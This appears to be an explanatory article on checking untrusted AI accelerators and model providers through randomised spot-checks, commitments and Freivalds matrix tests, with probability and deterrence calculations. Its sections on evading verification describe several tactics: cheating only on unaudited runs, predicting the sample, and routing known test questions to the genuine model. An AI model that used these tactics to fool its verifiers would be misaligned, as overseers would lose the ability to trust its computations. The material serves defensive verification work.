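# Verifying an untrusted AI accelerator by randomly re-checking its intermediate results

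## The problem and the basic procedure

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), that quickly does the large matrix calculations neural networks need. Most users accept its results unchecked, because repeating the whole calculation elsewhere would require a second fast machine. Users who have some reason to doubt the chip or the people running it can use spot-checking, in which a slower processor re-checks a random sample of the accelerator's intermediate results. The verifier is the party that wants the assurance, and the trusted processor is the slower processor, whose results the verifier accepts. Full verification covers every step, either by repeating the computation or by checking a mathematical proof of its correctness, and it usually takes far more computation than spot-checking.

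### Why anyone would use a chip they cannot trust

The oldest worry is that a chip's manufacturer could undermine the way it works. Engineers call malicious circuitry added for this purpose a hardware Trojan. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) raises this problem for the many companies and governments that design chips but outsource the manufacturing. Making the chips at home was often not a solution, since only five nations had top-end chip factories at the time. India's technology was 25 years behind the best, and about a hundred million times worse on a measure that multiplies chip area by energy use. Ordering the same chip from two factories and comparing the outputs fails if the factories collude. The paper instead proposes pairing the fast, untrusted chip with a slower, trusted one, which checks a proof that the fast chip supplies with each answer.

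Sometimes the chip is sound but the company running it is untrusted. People who use a language model over the internet cannot see the machines or the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could be tempted to advertise Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion weights, but serve the 70-billion version or a quantized copy, which stores each number less precisely to save memory. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such substitution in 24 model services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a comparison with a fingerprint of the official model's answers. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. These results are consistent with substitution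 but do not prove it, and they cannot establish anyone's intent.

The hardest case is a data centre owned by a rival state. Suppose two governments agree to deploy only AI models both have approved. Each would want evidence of what the other's machines compute, but neither would hand over its weights or its customers' data. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side supply its own trusted computers to re-run samples of the declared work. Cankaya treats any chip made abroad as untrusted, even after inspection. One known type of hardware Trojan changes only the dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey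 that found no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

Governments already act on this sort of suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 accelerator (Fortune, 2025). The regulator was worried about tracking and remote shut-off rather than false results, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later the United States was drafting a ban on Chinese-made devices in data centres, according to Stan (2026).

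Whether a processor counts as trusted therefore depends on who has to trust it. It might be a chip from an older domestic factory, or one made before Trojans became a concern. It might also be an enclave (or trusted execution environment), a hardware-protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Duy, Noh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* that in Intel's version, the hardware shields the enclave's memory even from the operating system. The enclave can also produce a signature over its own code, which a distant client can verify with the manufacturer's public key. A client can thus have a trusted processor inside a stranger's data centre, next to the stranger's GPU. The client must still trust the enclave's manufacturer, and Duy and colleagues review many attacks that extract secrets from enclaves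 through indirect signals such as timing. Between rival states, Cankaya doubts that either side would rely on a commercial vendor to resist a government's pressure.

### What a neural network leaves behind

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The input to a layer is a list of numbers, x. The layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights, W, to give y = xW. It then applies a simple operation, σ, to the numbers in y; a common choice replaces every negative number with zero. The result becomes the input to the next layer, so that

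x_{i+1} = σ(x_i W_i),

where i counts the layers. The matrix products account for nearly all the work. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, measured VGG16, an image-recognition network, on a single processor thread and found that the simple operations took about 1.5 per cent of the computation. Language models have a more complicated layout, but they too consist mostly of matrix products with cheaper operations in between, and they repeat the sequence for each fragment of text they produce.

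An intermediate result is any value produced between the input and the final output, such as a layer's activations (the list of numbers it outputs) or a matrix product. Software normally discards these values once the next layer has used them. For a spot-check, the operator has to keep them or be able to regenerate them exactly.

Sampling is practical because small parts of the computation can be rechecked separately. Each entry of a matrix product depends on only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while recomputing a single entry takes 4,096. The trusted processor can also check a step in the middle of the network without recomputing the earlier ones, because each step's inputs are recorded.

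### The spot-check in five steps

1. The accelerator runs the computation, and its operator keeps the intermediate results together with the inputs to each step.
2. The operator fixes the results by sending the verifier a commitment, a short cryptographic value that makes any later change to the data detectable. Usually this is a hash, a fixed-length digest of the data. Changing one number changes the digest, and finding different data with the same digest is infeasible in practice.
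3. The trusted processor picks some of the results at random. This choice is the challenge, and it comes only after the commitment.
4. The operator hands over the recorded inputs and outputs for the chosen results. The trusted processor confirms that they match the commitment and recomputes each result from its inputs.
5. The trusted processor compares its own values with the accelerator's. Honest machines can differ slightly in rounding, so the check allows a small difference, the tolerance. Anything larger counts as a mismatch.

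If the trusted processor sits beside the accelerator and receives each result directly, it does not need the hash because it already holds a copy that the operator cannot change.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Let matrix A have the rows (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 1) and (5, 2, 2), and let B have the rows (1, 2, 0), (3, 1, 4) and (2, 0, 5). The accelerator returns a product with the rows (11, 5, 19), (14, 4, 24) and (15, 12, 18). The trusted processor happens to draw the entry in row 2, column 3. It takes the second row of A, (0, 4, 1), and the third column of B, (0, 4, 5), and computes

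0×0 + 4×4 + 1×5 = 21.

The accelerator returned 24, so the check found a false result. The check took three multiplications, while recomputing the whole product would have taken 27. The other eight entries are correct, so checking any one of them instead would have missed the error.

Suppose the random checks miss the false entry, the 24 passes into the next layer, and the accelerator does everything after that correctly. Every later step passes its check, because the trusted processor recomputes each step from recorded inputs that already contain the error. The final output may be badly wrong, but the original entry is still the only false result the checks can find.

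If the operator cannot produce data that match the commitment, Cankaya would count that as an outright failure. If the data match but the recomputed value differs, the operator may have lied about the work, or a technical fault may have caused the difference, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. That calls for an investigation under rules that both sides agreed on beforehand.

### Three kinds of wrongdoing

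The chance that random re-checking catches a false result depends on how many results are false, which varies enormously with the attacker's goal.

A saboteur may need to alter only one value to change a network's answer, and a small random sample of intermediate results would probably miss that change. Swapping the two highest scores in the last layer of an image classifier changes its answer but leaves millions of earlier results intact. *FINN-Tro* (2026) demonstrated sabotage of a final layer on a real circuit board, where malicious logic made the accelerator less accurate while the accelerator ran at nearly normal speed.

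A provider trying to save money has to skip or simplify much of the work, because leaving out one multiplication saves almost nothing. If the provider swaps in a smaller model, almost every intermediate result will be wrong, so checking a few should be enough to detect the swap. Quantization is harder to detect. It changes most values only slightly, so whether a check catches it depends on how much error the check tolerates. Providers can also cheat on only some requests. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assumes an "economically rational" provider that cuts its costs as far as it can without being detected and may switch between models from one request to the next.

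The operator may also do the arithmetic correctly but run a different workload from the one declared. If the operator declares one model and runs another, the spot-check still works, because recomputing with the declared weights gives different numbers. But an undeclared training run leaves the verifier no records to sample. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore separates checking declared work from showing that no large-scale work went undeclared. To cover undeclared work, Cankaya and colleagues propose hashing all the data entering and leaving the data centre, so that the operator has to account for all of it. Even with complete records, checking the arithmetic cannot reveal that an approved model was put to a forbidden use. Cankaya considers this the most challenging violation to defend against, and proposes using software to screen the content of the sampled work.

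### Cheating when detection is costly

Random checks are most useful against people who have something to lose. Aumann and Lindell formally defined this kind of opponent in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Cryptographers had mostly studied opponents that follow the rules but try to learn secrets, and opponents that may do anything. A covert adversary falls between the two, because it is willing to cheat but only if it expects to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell thought this was a fair description of many businesses, political bodies and diplomatic services. They call a protocol secure with deterrence factor ε if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. ε need not be close to 1, and their basic protocol achieves one half.

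In Cankaya's version for AI hardware, cheating stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection multiplied by the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Any detection probability above 1 per cent should deter a provider that could save $10,000 by serving a cheaper model but would lose a $1 million contract if the client found out.

Deterrence may fail against a state that planted a Trojan for a single use in a crisis, since the state might use it even if discovery afterwards were certain. Penalties also cannot deter accidental faults in a chip, although the same check can expose the resulting errors. Deterrence is weaker if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction, which is another reason to decide in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

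### What any such check takes for granted

The verifier needs an independent way to check the computation's initial inputs. Recomputing a step shows only that the output follows from the recorded input, so a calculation on the wrong weights or an invented user request can still pass. A client knows what text it sent, and a verifier can keep a hash of the approved weights. In Tramèr and Boneh's system, the enclave has the model from the start.

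The trusted processor also needs access to the intermediate results. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a small checking processor beside each accelerator, and warns that checks become difficult if hidden state inside the accelerator affects its results. Anyone who collects enough pairs of x and y from one layer can solve for its weights, so the owner of a valuable model will not want an outsider to see these pairs. The recomputation may therefore have to take place in an enclave, or in a sealed facility that releases only the verdict.

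Finally, nobody on the accelerator's side may be able to predict which results will be checked, because an operator who knew could compute those honestly and cheat on the rest. The verifier must therefore reveal its choice only after the operator has committed to its results. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) identifies an earlier scheme that lacked this commitment, in which the verifier requested evidence only after the provider had served the user. The provider could serve users from a cheaper model and run the advertised one just to answer the verifier. Fixed test questions have a similar weakness, since a provider can learn to recognise them and send them to the genuine model. The trusted processor must also keep its random numbers secret from the accelerator, which Wahby and colleagues note may require separate power supplies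 and shielding against electromagnetic leaks. If two parties distrust each other's random numbers, they can generate them jointly with a coin-flip protocol, a cryptographic procedure that lets neither side determine the result alone.

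## Theory: the chance that a random sample finds a false result

A spot-check misses the false results when every result in its sample is correct. The chance of this depends on three numbers: M, the number of intermediate results available for checking; b, the number that are false; and s, the number that the trusted processor checks. The formulas below assume that the trusted processor picks its sample uniformly at random after the operator has committed to the results, never picks the same result twice, and recognises every false result it recomputes.

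### Deriving the formula

On the first draw, M − b of the M results are correct, so the draw misses the false ones with probability (M − b)/M. That leaves M − 1 results, of which M − b − 1 are correct, so the second draw misses with probability (M − b − 1)/(M − 1). The chance that all s draws miss is the product

(M − b)/M × (M − b − 1)/(M − 1) × … × (M − b − s + 1)/(M − s + 1).

Counting samples gives the same number. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(M, s) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(M − b, s) of them contain only correct results. The detection probability is therefore

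p = 1 − C(M − b, s)/C(M, s).

Suppose two of the nine entries in a 3 × 3 matrix product are false and the trusted processor checks three at random. The chance that it misses both is 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 = 5/12, so the chance that it finds at least one is 7/12, or about 58 per cent.

A simpler formula is accurate enough for most purposes. Let f = b/M be the false fraction. Every draw that misses takes a correct result out of the pool, so the next draw is slightly more likely to hit a false one. Ignoring that small improvement and treating every draw as a miss with probability 1 − f gives

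p ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^s.

Liu and Tsai (2026) prove in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, by comparing the two products factor by factor, that the approximation never overstates the detection probability. A verifier who relies on it therefore errs on the safe side. The difference matters only when the sample is a large share of all the results. If one of 100 results is false and the verifier checks 50, the exact probability is 50 per cent and the approximation gives 39.5 per cent.

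### How many checks are enough

Solving the approximation for s gives the sample size for any desired detection probability:

s = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − f), rounded up.

For 95 per cent detection this is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f).

| False fraction f | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
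| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so the 95 per cent column is roughly 3/f. Rivest calls this the "Rule of Three" in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*. False results that are ten times rarer take ten times as many checks to find. Raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 per cent takes only about 50 per cent more checks.

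The size of the workload does not appear in this formula and has little effect in the exact one. If 1 per cent of the results are false, 95 per cent detection takes 258 checks in a workload of 1,000 results, 294 in a workload of 10,000, and 299 in a workload of a million or more. The sample is about a quarter of the smallest workload and 0.03 per cent of the million. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) tabulates the same effect for a false fraction of 10 per cent. Ten draws find a false item with probability 0.670 among 100 items, 0.653 among 1,000 and 0.651 among 10,000. A slow trusted processor can therefore check a fast accelerator, because if the accelerator produces a thousand times more results and the same share are false, the processor needs about the same number of checks.

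The advantage disappears if the number of false results stays fixed while the workload grows, because f then shrinks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses a related formula to calculate how many chips an inspector must examine to find evidence of a forbidden training run. For a 90 per cent chance of catching a run as large as the one that produced Google's PaLM language model, the inspector needs about 2,980 inspections a year if the owner has 100,000 chips, and about 299,000 if the owner has ten million, because the same run then occupies a share of the owner's chips that is one hundredth as large.

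In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) compared the formula with the results of actual cheating. They trained small neural networks, skipped the last 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the training, and filled the gap in the record with copies of the last genuine state. The verifier then re-ran ten randomly chosen segments of 50 training steps each. According to the formula, at most 35, 3 and 0.1 per cent of the faked runs should pass, respectively. In the experiments, 31–49, 2–4 and 0 per cent passed.

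The 49 per cent came from an image-recognition network, for which 22 of 45 faked runs passed. In 21 of these, all ten draws missed the faked part. The exact formula gives a 30 per cent chance of that, but it happened in 47 per cent of the 45 runs. This difference is unlikely but possible in so small a test. In the remaining run, the verifier drew a false segment, but 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine and the error fell within the tolerance.

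### A single false result

With b = 1, the exact formula reduces to

p = s/M.

If exactly one of a million results is false, checking 299 of them at random has a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. A 95 per cent chance requires 950,000 checks, which is almost as much work as checking everything. Checking ten segments, as Nguyen and colleagues do, would expose a single segment tampered with to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, for example, only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time, depending on the length of the run.

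A few false results are almost as hard to find as one. Liu and Tsai consider a compressed file of a language model with 7 billion weights, divided into about 27 million blocks. If an attacker alters 100 blocks, a verifier must recompute at least 260,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing, and about 810,000 are certain to be enough for that chance.

One false value in a neural network changes every later layer, but the later steps can still pass their checks, as with the false 24 in the earlier example. Each check tests only one relation, that a step's recorded output follows from its recorded input. Suppose an accelerator runs ten layers correctly and the operator then replaces the recorded output of layer 4. Two relations are now false, because layer 4's output no longer follows from its input and layer 5's output does not follow from the new value. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in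 *Seal, Then Sample* that an attacker who wants only one false relation has to recompute everything after the change.

A sabotaged chip that corrupts layer 4 normally computes layers 5 to 10 from that corrupted result, so nine of the ten relations still hold. Lim and Yong add that checking each step more rigorously would not help, because it would not make the sample more likely to include the false step.

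Dividing the work into larger pieces does not help either. In a product of two 3 × 3 matrices with one false entry, recomputing a whole row takes nine multiplications and has a one-in-three chance of finding the error. Recomputing three separate entries takes the same number of multiplications and has the same chance. Larger pieces help only if the trusted processor can check a piece with fewer operations than it would need to recompute it.

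### The objection that auditing misses the step that matters

Setty, Blumberg and Walfish (2011), in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, rejected spot-checking for this reason. They argued that if a remote computer alters one key bit in an intermediate step, an audit will probably miss the change unless it repeats nearly the whole computation. The risk is greatest when the party doing the computation understands it better than the client does and so knows which bit to change. They preferred an encoded proof, which spreads any single error so widely that a few queries expose it, though it requires far more computation from the remote computer.

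The objection is correct for one computation with one altered value, where the chance of finding that value is s/M. People who check stored files have the same problem. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues) reports that checking 460 random blocks detects the loss of 1 per cent of a file more than 99 per cent of the time, but that sampling is a poor way to find one damaged block. The paper's remedy is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks that the owner can use to repair small losses. An attacker then has to damage many blocks to do any harm, and sampling easily detects that much damage.

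This remedy works because the owner encodes the file before handing it over. Verifying a computation requires a different remedy because intermediate results do not exist until the accelerator computes them, and encoding a false value afterwards would only preserve it.

If a faulty or sabotaged chip makes the same error in every run, each run gives the verifier a new sample, and the chance of catching the error at least once in k audits is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance in a single audit. Suppose that each run has a million results, one of them false, and the trusted processor checks 100. The chance of catching the error is 0.01 per cent in one run, but 95 per cent over 29,956 runs, which a busy service might complete in a day. That takes about three million checks, or three times the number of results in a single run. On average, though, the chip returns about 10,000 false answers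 before the verifier catches the error, and if an attacker corrupts only one run, the verifier gets only one sample. For the 70-billion-weight model that Lim and Yong tested, catching a recurring single error with 95 per cent probability would take 160 independent audits.

A verifier can also check the most important steps every time. Lim and Yong always check the steps that touch the user's text and the final answer, and choose the others at random. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recommends that clients worried about poisoned training data check the input to every training step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives a general formula for checking steps with different probabilities. If the verifier checks step t with a hidden probability p_t, the detection probability is one minus the product of (1 − p_t) over all the false steps.

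Suppose that a computation has 1,000 steps and the trusted processor can check 100 of them. If it chooses the steps uniformly at random, each has a 10 per cent chance of being checked. If it always checks 50 critical steps and chooses the other 50 at random, each of the remaining 950 steps has a chance of about 5.3 per cent. The processor then always catches tampering with a critical step but is less likely to catch it elsewhere.

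The verifier therefore has to know which steps are critical, so Setty and colleagues' point about superior knowledge applies here. An attacker can compute the final step correctly but corrupt its input. If the attacker could do equal harm at any step, the verifier does best to check all steps equally often, because the attacker would target any step that was checked less.

The third answer is to use a check that covers a whole operation but takes little compute. A Freivalds check tests an entire matrix product with a random vector, so one wrong entry anywhere in the product is very likely to make the check fail. M is then the number of matrix products rather than entries, and the trusted processor may be able to check them all. Of the three answers, only this one is likely to catch a single false entry that occurs once, in a place the verifier did not expect.

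### When the formulas do not hold

If the operator knows the sample in advance, the detection probability is zero regardless of the sample's size. Partial knowledge can be nearly as damaging. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the trainer commits to the record one epoch (one pass through the training data) at a time, and the verifier then reveals which segments of that epoch it will check. The total number of checks is fixed, so once the trainer has seen them all, it can fake the rest of the run without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding independently for each segment, with a fixed probability, whether to check it, so that the trainer cannot infer anything about later choices from past ones. If the sample is computed from the commitment itself, an operator could also prepare one commitment after another until the resulting sample misses the false results.

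**Chips that cheat only on unaudited runs.** The formulas assume that whether a result is false doesn't depend on whether it will be checked. If a chip cheats on 10 per cent of its results but never on those the verifier will see, f is zero among the results the verifier sees. A chip could do this if its operator saved intermediate results only during audited runs, because it could detect the extra time and memory that saving takes. The defence is to save and commit to the results of every run, and only then choose which runs to audit. Shavit proposes that chips occasionally record the model weights in their memory, and warns that they must do so at random times, because the operator could swap in fake weights just before a scheduled recording.

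**Correlated errors.** False results often occur together, for instance because one faulty circuit computes a whole tile (a rectangular block of entries in a matrix product). This clustering doesn't affect the chance of detection if the trusted processor draws individual entries from the entire workload, but it can change that chance greatly if the processor draws whole tiles. Suppose there are 100 tiles of 4,096 entries each, and every entry in one tile is false. Recomputing one random tile finds the fault 1 per cent of the time. Recomputing 4,096 entries drawn at random from all the tiles takes the same effort and almost always finds it. If instead each tile contains one false entry, recomputing any tile always finds one, while the scattered sample finds one only about 63 per cent of the time. A verifier who does not know how the errors are arranged has reason to use both methods.

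Samples can also be less independent than they appear. Lim and Yong save work by combining several users' requests into one proof, but the combined requests share one sample, so twelve of them give the verifier only one chance to catch the provider. If the trusted processor runs the same faulty software as the accelerator, both may produce the same error, and no amount of sampling will reveal it.

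**Imperfect checks.** If the tolerance is loose, a false result can pass even when the trusted processor recomputes it. If a check detects a false result with probability d, and a fraction f of results are false, each random check finds one with probability d × f. At f = 1 per cent and d = 0.5, 95 per cent detection takes 598 checks instead of the 299 needed with perfect checks. A tight tolerance can cause false alarms, which become more likely as the sample grows. If an honest result fails its check once in a thousand times, and these failures are independent, a sample of 299 will wrongly flag about 26 per cent of honest workloads. A larger sample therefore requires a lower rate of false alarms per check.

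### When cheating stops paying

A verifier does not always need a high detection probability, because a low one may be enough to discourage cheating. Let G be what a cheat gains if nobody notices and L the penalty if somebody does. Cheating pays only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L.

Cheating stops being profitable once the penalty is at least (1 − p)/p times the gain from cheating, where p is the chance of being caught. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) derived this condition in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* for projects that distribute work to strangers' computers. One case they had in mind was SETI@home, in which volunteers' computers searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Someone had released altered SETI@home software that did no computation and returned made-up results.

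At a detection probability of 1 per cent, the penalty has to be 99 times the gain. At 10 per cent it has to be nine times the gain, at 50 per cent equal to it, and at 95 per cent a nineteenth of it. In Cankaya's version of the rule, the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, but this barely changes the required penalty when the detection probability is small.

The value of p must include the chance that an audit takes place. If the verifier audits one job in ten and each audit has a 1 per cent chance of success, p is 0.1 per cent and the penalty has to be 999 times the gain. Aumann and Lindell point out that the penalty can also be embarrassment or bad publicity, rather than a fine. These may cost a company more than any contract but are hard to quantify.

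A provider that cheats to save money can expect to lose money if the penalty L is at least C, the cost of doing the job honestly. Faking a fraction f of the results saves f × C. Faking fewer results lowers both the risk and the saving. With one random check per job, the chance p of being caught equals f, so the expected gain is (1 − f) × f × C and the expected loss is f × L. For example, on a job that costs $1,000 with a $1,000 penalty, faking a tenth of the results brings an expected gain of $90 and an expected loss of $100. With s checks per job, a penalty of C/s is enough. This assumes that savings are proportional to the number of false results and that every false result fails its check. Quantization may violate both assumptions, since it makes the whole computation cheaper while changing most values only slightly.

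Sabotage is different because a single false result may be worth as much to the attacker as a thousand. If one result in a million is false and the verifier checks 299 of them, the penalty has to be about 3,300 times the gain to deter the attacker. A covert adversary that values the sabotage at $10,000 would have to fear losing about $33 million. Some companies have that much to lose, but if the sabotage were worth $10 million to the attacker, the loss would have to be about $33 billion.

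For an adversary that does not care about being caught, L is zero, and cheating is worthwhile at any detection probability below 1. Belenkiy and colleagues treat such malicious contractors separately because fines and rewards do not influence them. Detection can still limit the damage if the verifier withholds each answer until the check is complete. At a detection probability of 95 per cent, one attempt in 20 would then succeed. But if the adversary has to change only one of a million results and the trusted processor checks 299 of them, about 99.97 per cent of attempts succeed. If people act on the answer before the check is complete, every attempt succeeds, and the check can only reveal the cheating afterwards.

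## Theory: checking a whole matrix product with a random vector

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test an entire matrix product without recomputing any of its entries. Suppose the accelerator receives two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C that should equal AB. The trusted processor then does the following:

1. It draws a random vector r, a column of n numbers.
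2. It computes Br and multiplies the result by A, which gives A(Br).
3. It computes Cr.
4. It accepts C if the two vectors are equal and rejects it if they differ.

The order of multiplication in step 2 matters because computing AB first would repeat the accelerator's work, while multiplying a matrix by a vector uses each of the matrix's n² entries only once. The whole test takes three such multiplications. In exact arithmetic, a correct C always passes, so the test never raises a false alarm, but a wrong C can also pass by chance.

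### The chance of missing an error

In the simplest version, each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry. Call it e, and say it is in row i and column j. The check passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i, which equals

e × r_j + t,

where t is the sum of the other terms in that row. Suppose the trusted processor draws r_j last, so that t is already fixed. Entry i is then t if r_j is 0, and t + e if r_j is 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the check fails at least half the time.

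The same argument works if the processor draws each entry from a larger set of numbers, S. The equation e × r_j + t = 0 has only one solution, so at most one of the |S| values of r_j makes the check miss the error, and the chance of a miss is at most 1/|S|. Solving the equation requires dividing by e, so the arithmetic must take place in a field, a number system that allows division by anything except zero, such as the integers modulo a prime.

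Repeating the test with k independent vectors lowers the bound to 1/|S|^k. With twenty vectors of zeros and ones, the test misses a wrong product less than once in a million times. Choosing the entries from a larger set lowers the bound even with a single vector. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses a field of 31-bit numbers, so a test with one vector misses a wrong product about once in two billion times.

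For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors of zeros and ones:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
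| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so the bound of one half is exact here. The mismatch is in the second position, so the second row of C is wrong. Recomputing that row would find the false entry.

The bound holds however the errors are arranged. The hardest errors to catch are those in which every row of D is a multiple of the same row, because if r cancels that row, it cancels all of them. A single wrong entry is an error of this kind. Simulations in *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (Hofmeister, Bitar and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that such errors escape most often. If two rows of D are not multiples of each other, r has to cancel both, and over a whole field the chance of a miss falls to at most 1/|S|².

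### Why the vector has to be random and late

An older technique, the Huang–Abraham scheme, compares the row and column sums of C with sums computed from A and B. Summing each row is the same as always choosing r = (1, 1, …, 1), and some errors always go undetected. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives the example of a product with rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). If a memory fault swaps its columns, the rows become (6, 5) and (6, 7), but every row and column sum stays the same.

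A saboteur can exploit any vector it knows in advance. If r = (1, 1), it could add 1 to one entry of C and subtract 1 from its neighbour in the same row without changing Cr. The trusted processor must therefore draw r only after the accelerator has committed to C, as it does when drawing a random sample. Kaltofen's *Proof-of-work protocols for AI-generated solutions in mathematics* proposes the same order for checking mathematics done by AI. The AI system sends part of its solution to an online service and only then receives the random bits for the next step.

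Fixed tests cannot replace random ones. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products*, proves that any check of real matrices that is certain to be right takes time that grows with the same power of n as multiplication.

### What the check costs

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications, while the check takes about 6n². Recomputing the product therefore takes about n/3 times as many operations as checking it, so the savings grow with the size of the matrices. For n = 4,096, recomputing takes about 137 billion operations and checking takes about 101 million, a ratio of about 1,365.

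Suppose that one of the 16.8 million entries in C is wrong. With the same 101 million operations, the trusted processor could recompute 12,288 randomly chosen entries, but it would have only a 0.07 per cent chance of finding the error. Checking with a single random vector of zeros and ones has at least a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and a vector of random 31-bit numbers is almost certain to. The vector check is more likely to find the error because Cr depends on every entry of C, not just a sample of them.

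The check saves less running time than operation counts suggest. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed the check with ten vectors on the same chips that did the multiplication. On AMD's MI300X accelerator, the check took 4.17 per cent as long as the multiplication at n = 8,192 and 0.59 per cent at n = 32,768. Based on operation counts, those figures would be 0.37 and 0.09 per cent. Accelerators multiply large square matrices at close to full speed, but when they multiply a matrix by a few vectors, they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Testing all ten vectors together, rather than one after another, made the check six to seven times faster on Nvidia's H100.

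### Could recomputing ever become as cheap?

In theory, matrices can be multiplied faster than by the ordinary method. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n becomes very large. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the best known value from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 it had fallen to about 2.37. Many researchers expect the true value to be 2, in which case recomputing a large product might eventually take little more work than checking it.

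In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, and formalised that result in Lean, a program that checks proofs. With an exponent of 9/4, the check takes fewer arithmetic operations than any method of recomputing the product, once the matrices are large enough. According to OpenAI's paper, multiplying two n × n matrices of any size takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, though the Lean proof does not cover this bound (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The check's 3n² multiplications are below that bound whenever n is above 1,296. At n = 4,096, the bound is 67 million and the check takes 50 million.

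In practice, the gap is far wider than these two numbers suggest. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs explicit algorithms with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired, but describes them as "galactic", because their constants are so large that the algorithms would be useless for matrices of any realistic size. Real accelerators will keep using close to 2n³ operations.

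### Fixed weights and secret projections

The check saves nothing when one of the matrices is a single row. This is common in language models, which produce text one token at a time, so for one user each layer computes y = xW for a single row of activations x. Checking this with a fresh vector r requires computing Wr, which takes as much work as computing xW.

One remedy is to check many inputs together. If 32 users' activations form the rows of a matrix X, the trusted processor can compute Wr once and then compare X(Wr) with Yr. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, this takes slightly more than 1/32 of the computation needed to recompute Y.

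Weights also stay the same from one request to the next, which allows a larger saving. Tramèr and Boneh have the trusted processor draw a random vector s once, compute Ws in advance and store both. For each later request it tests whether

y · s = x · (Ws),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The test takes one multiplication for each entry of x and y. For the same weight matrix, that is 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The processor no longer needs W itself, only two lists of 4,096 numbers.

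The vector s must now stay secret for as long as the processor uses it. Anyone who knows s can choose an error that satisfies the equation, and anyone who knows both W and Ws has a set of equations for working out s. An enclave can store s and Ws, provided it does not leak them.

Reusing s also weakens the guarantee, though only gradually. Tramèr and Boneh show that over n uses, the chance that a wrong result passes grows at most n-fold. With 31-bit numbers, that chance is still below 0.05 per cent after a million checks. But an operator who learns the outcome of each check can submit deliberate errors and find out which ones s does not cancel. Merbaum and colleagues consider this leakage a weakness of the method. Drawing a new s after every failed check would stop an operator from accumulating this knowledge.

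Merbaum and colleagues avoid the secret. They use a sparse random vector with only t nonzero entries, so the client combines only t rows of the weight matrix. They also apply an error-correcting code to both the weights and the claimed result, because without it the sparse vector would be no better than sampling. If one of the m entries in the result were wrong, the check would include it with probability t/m.

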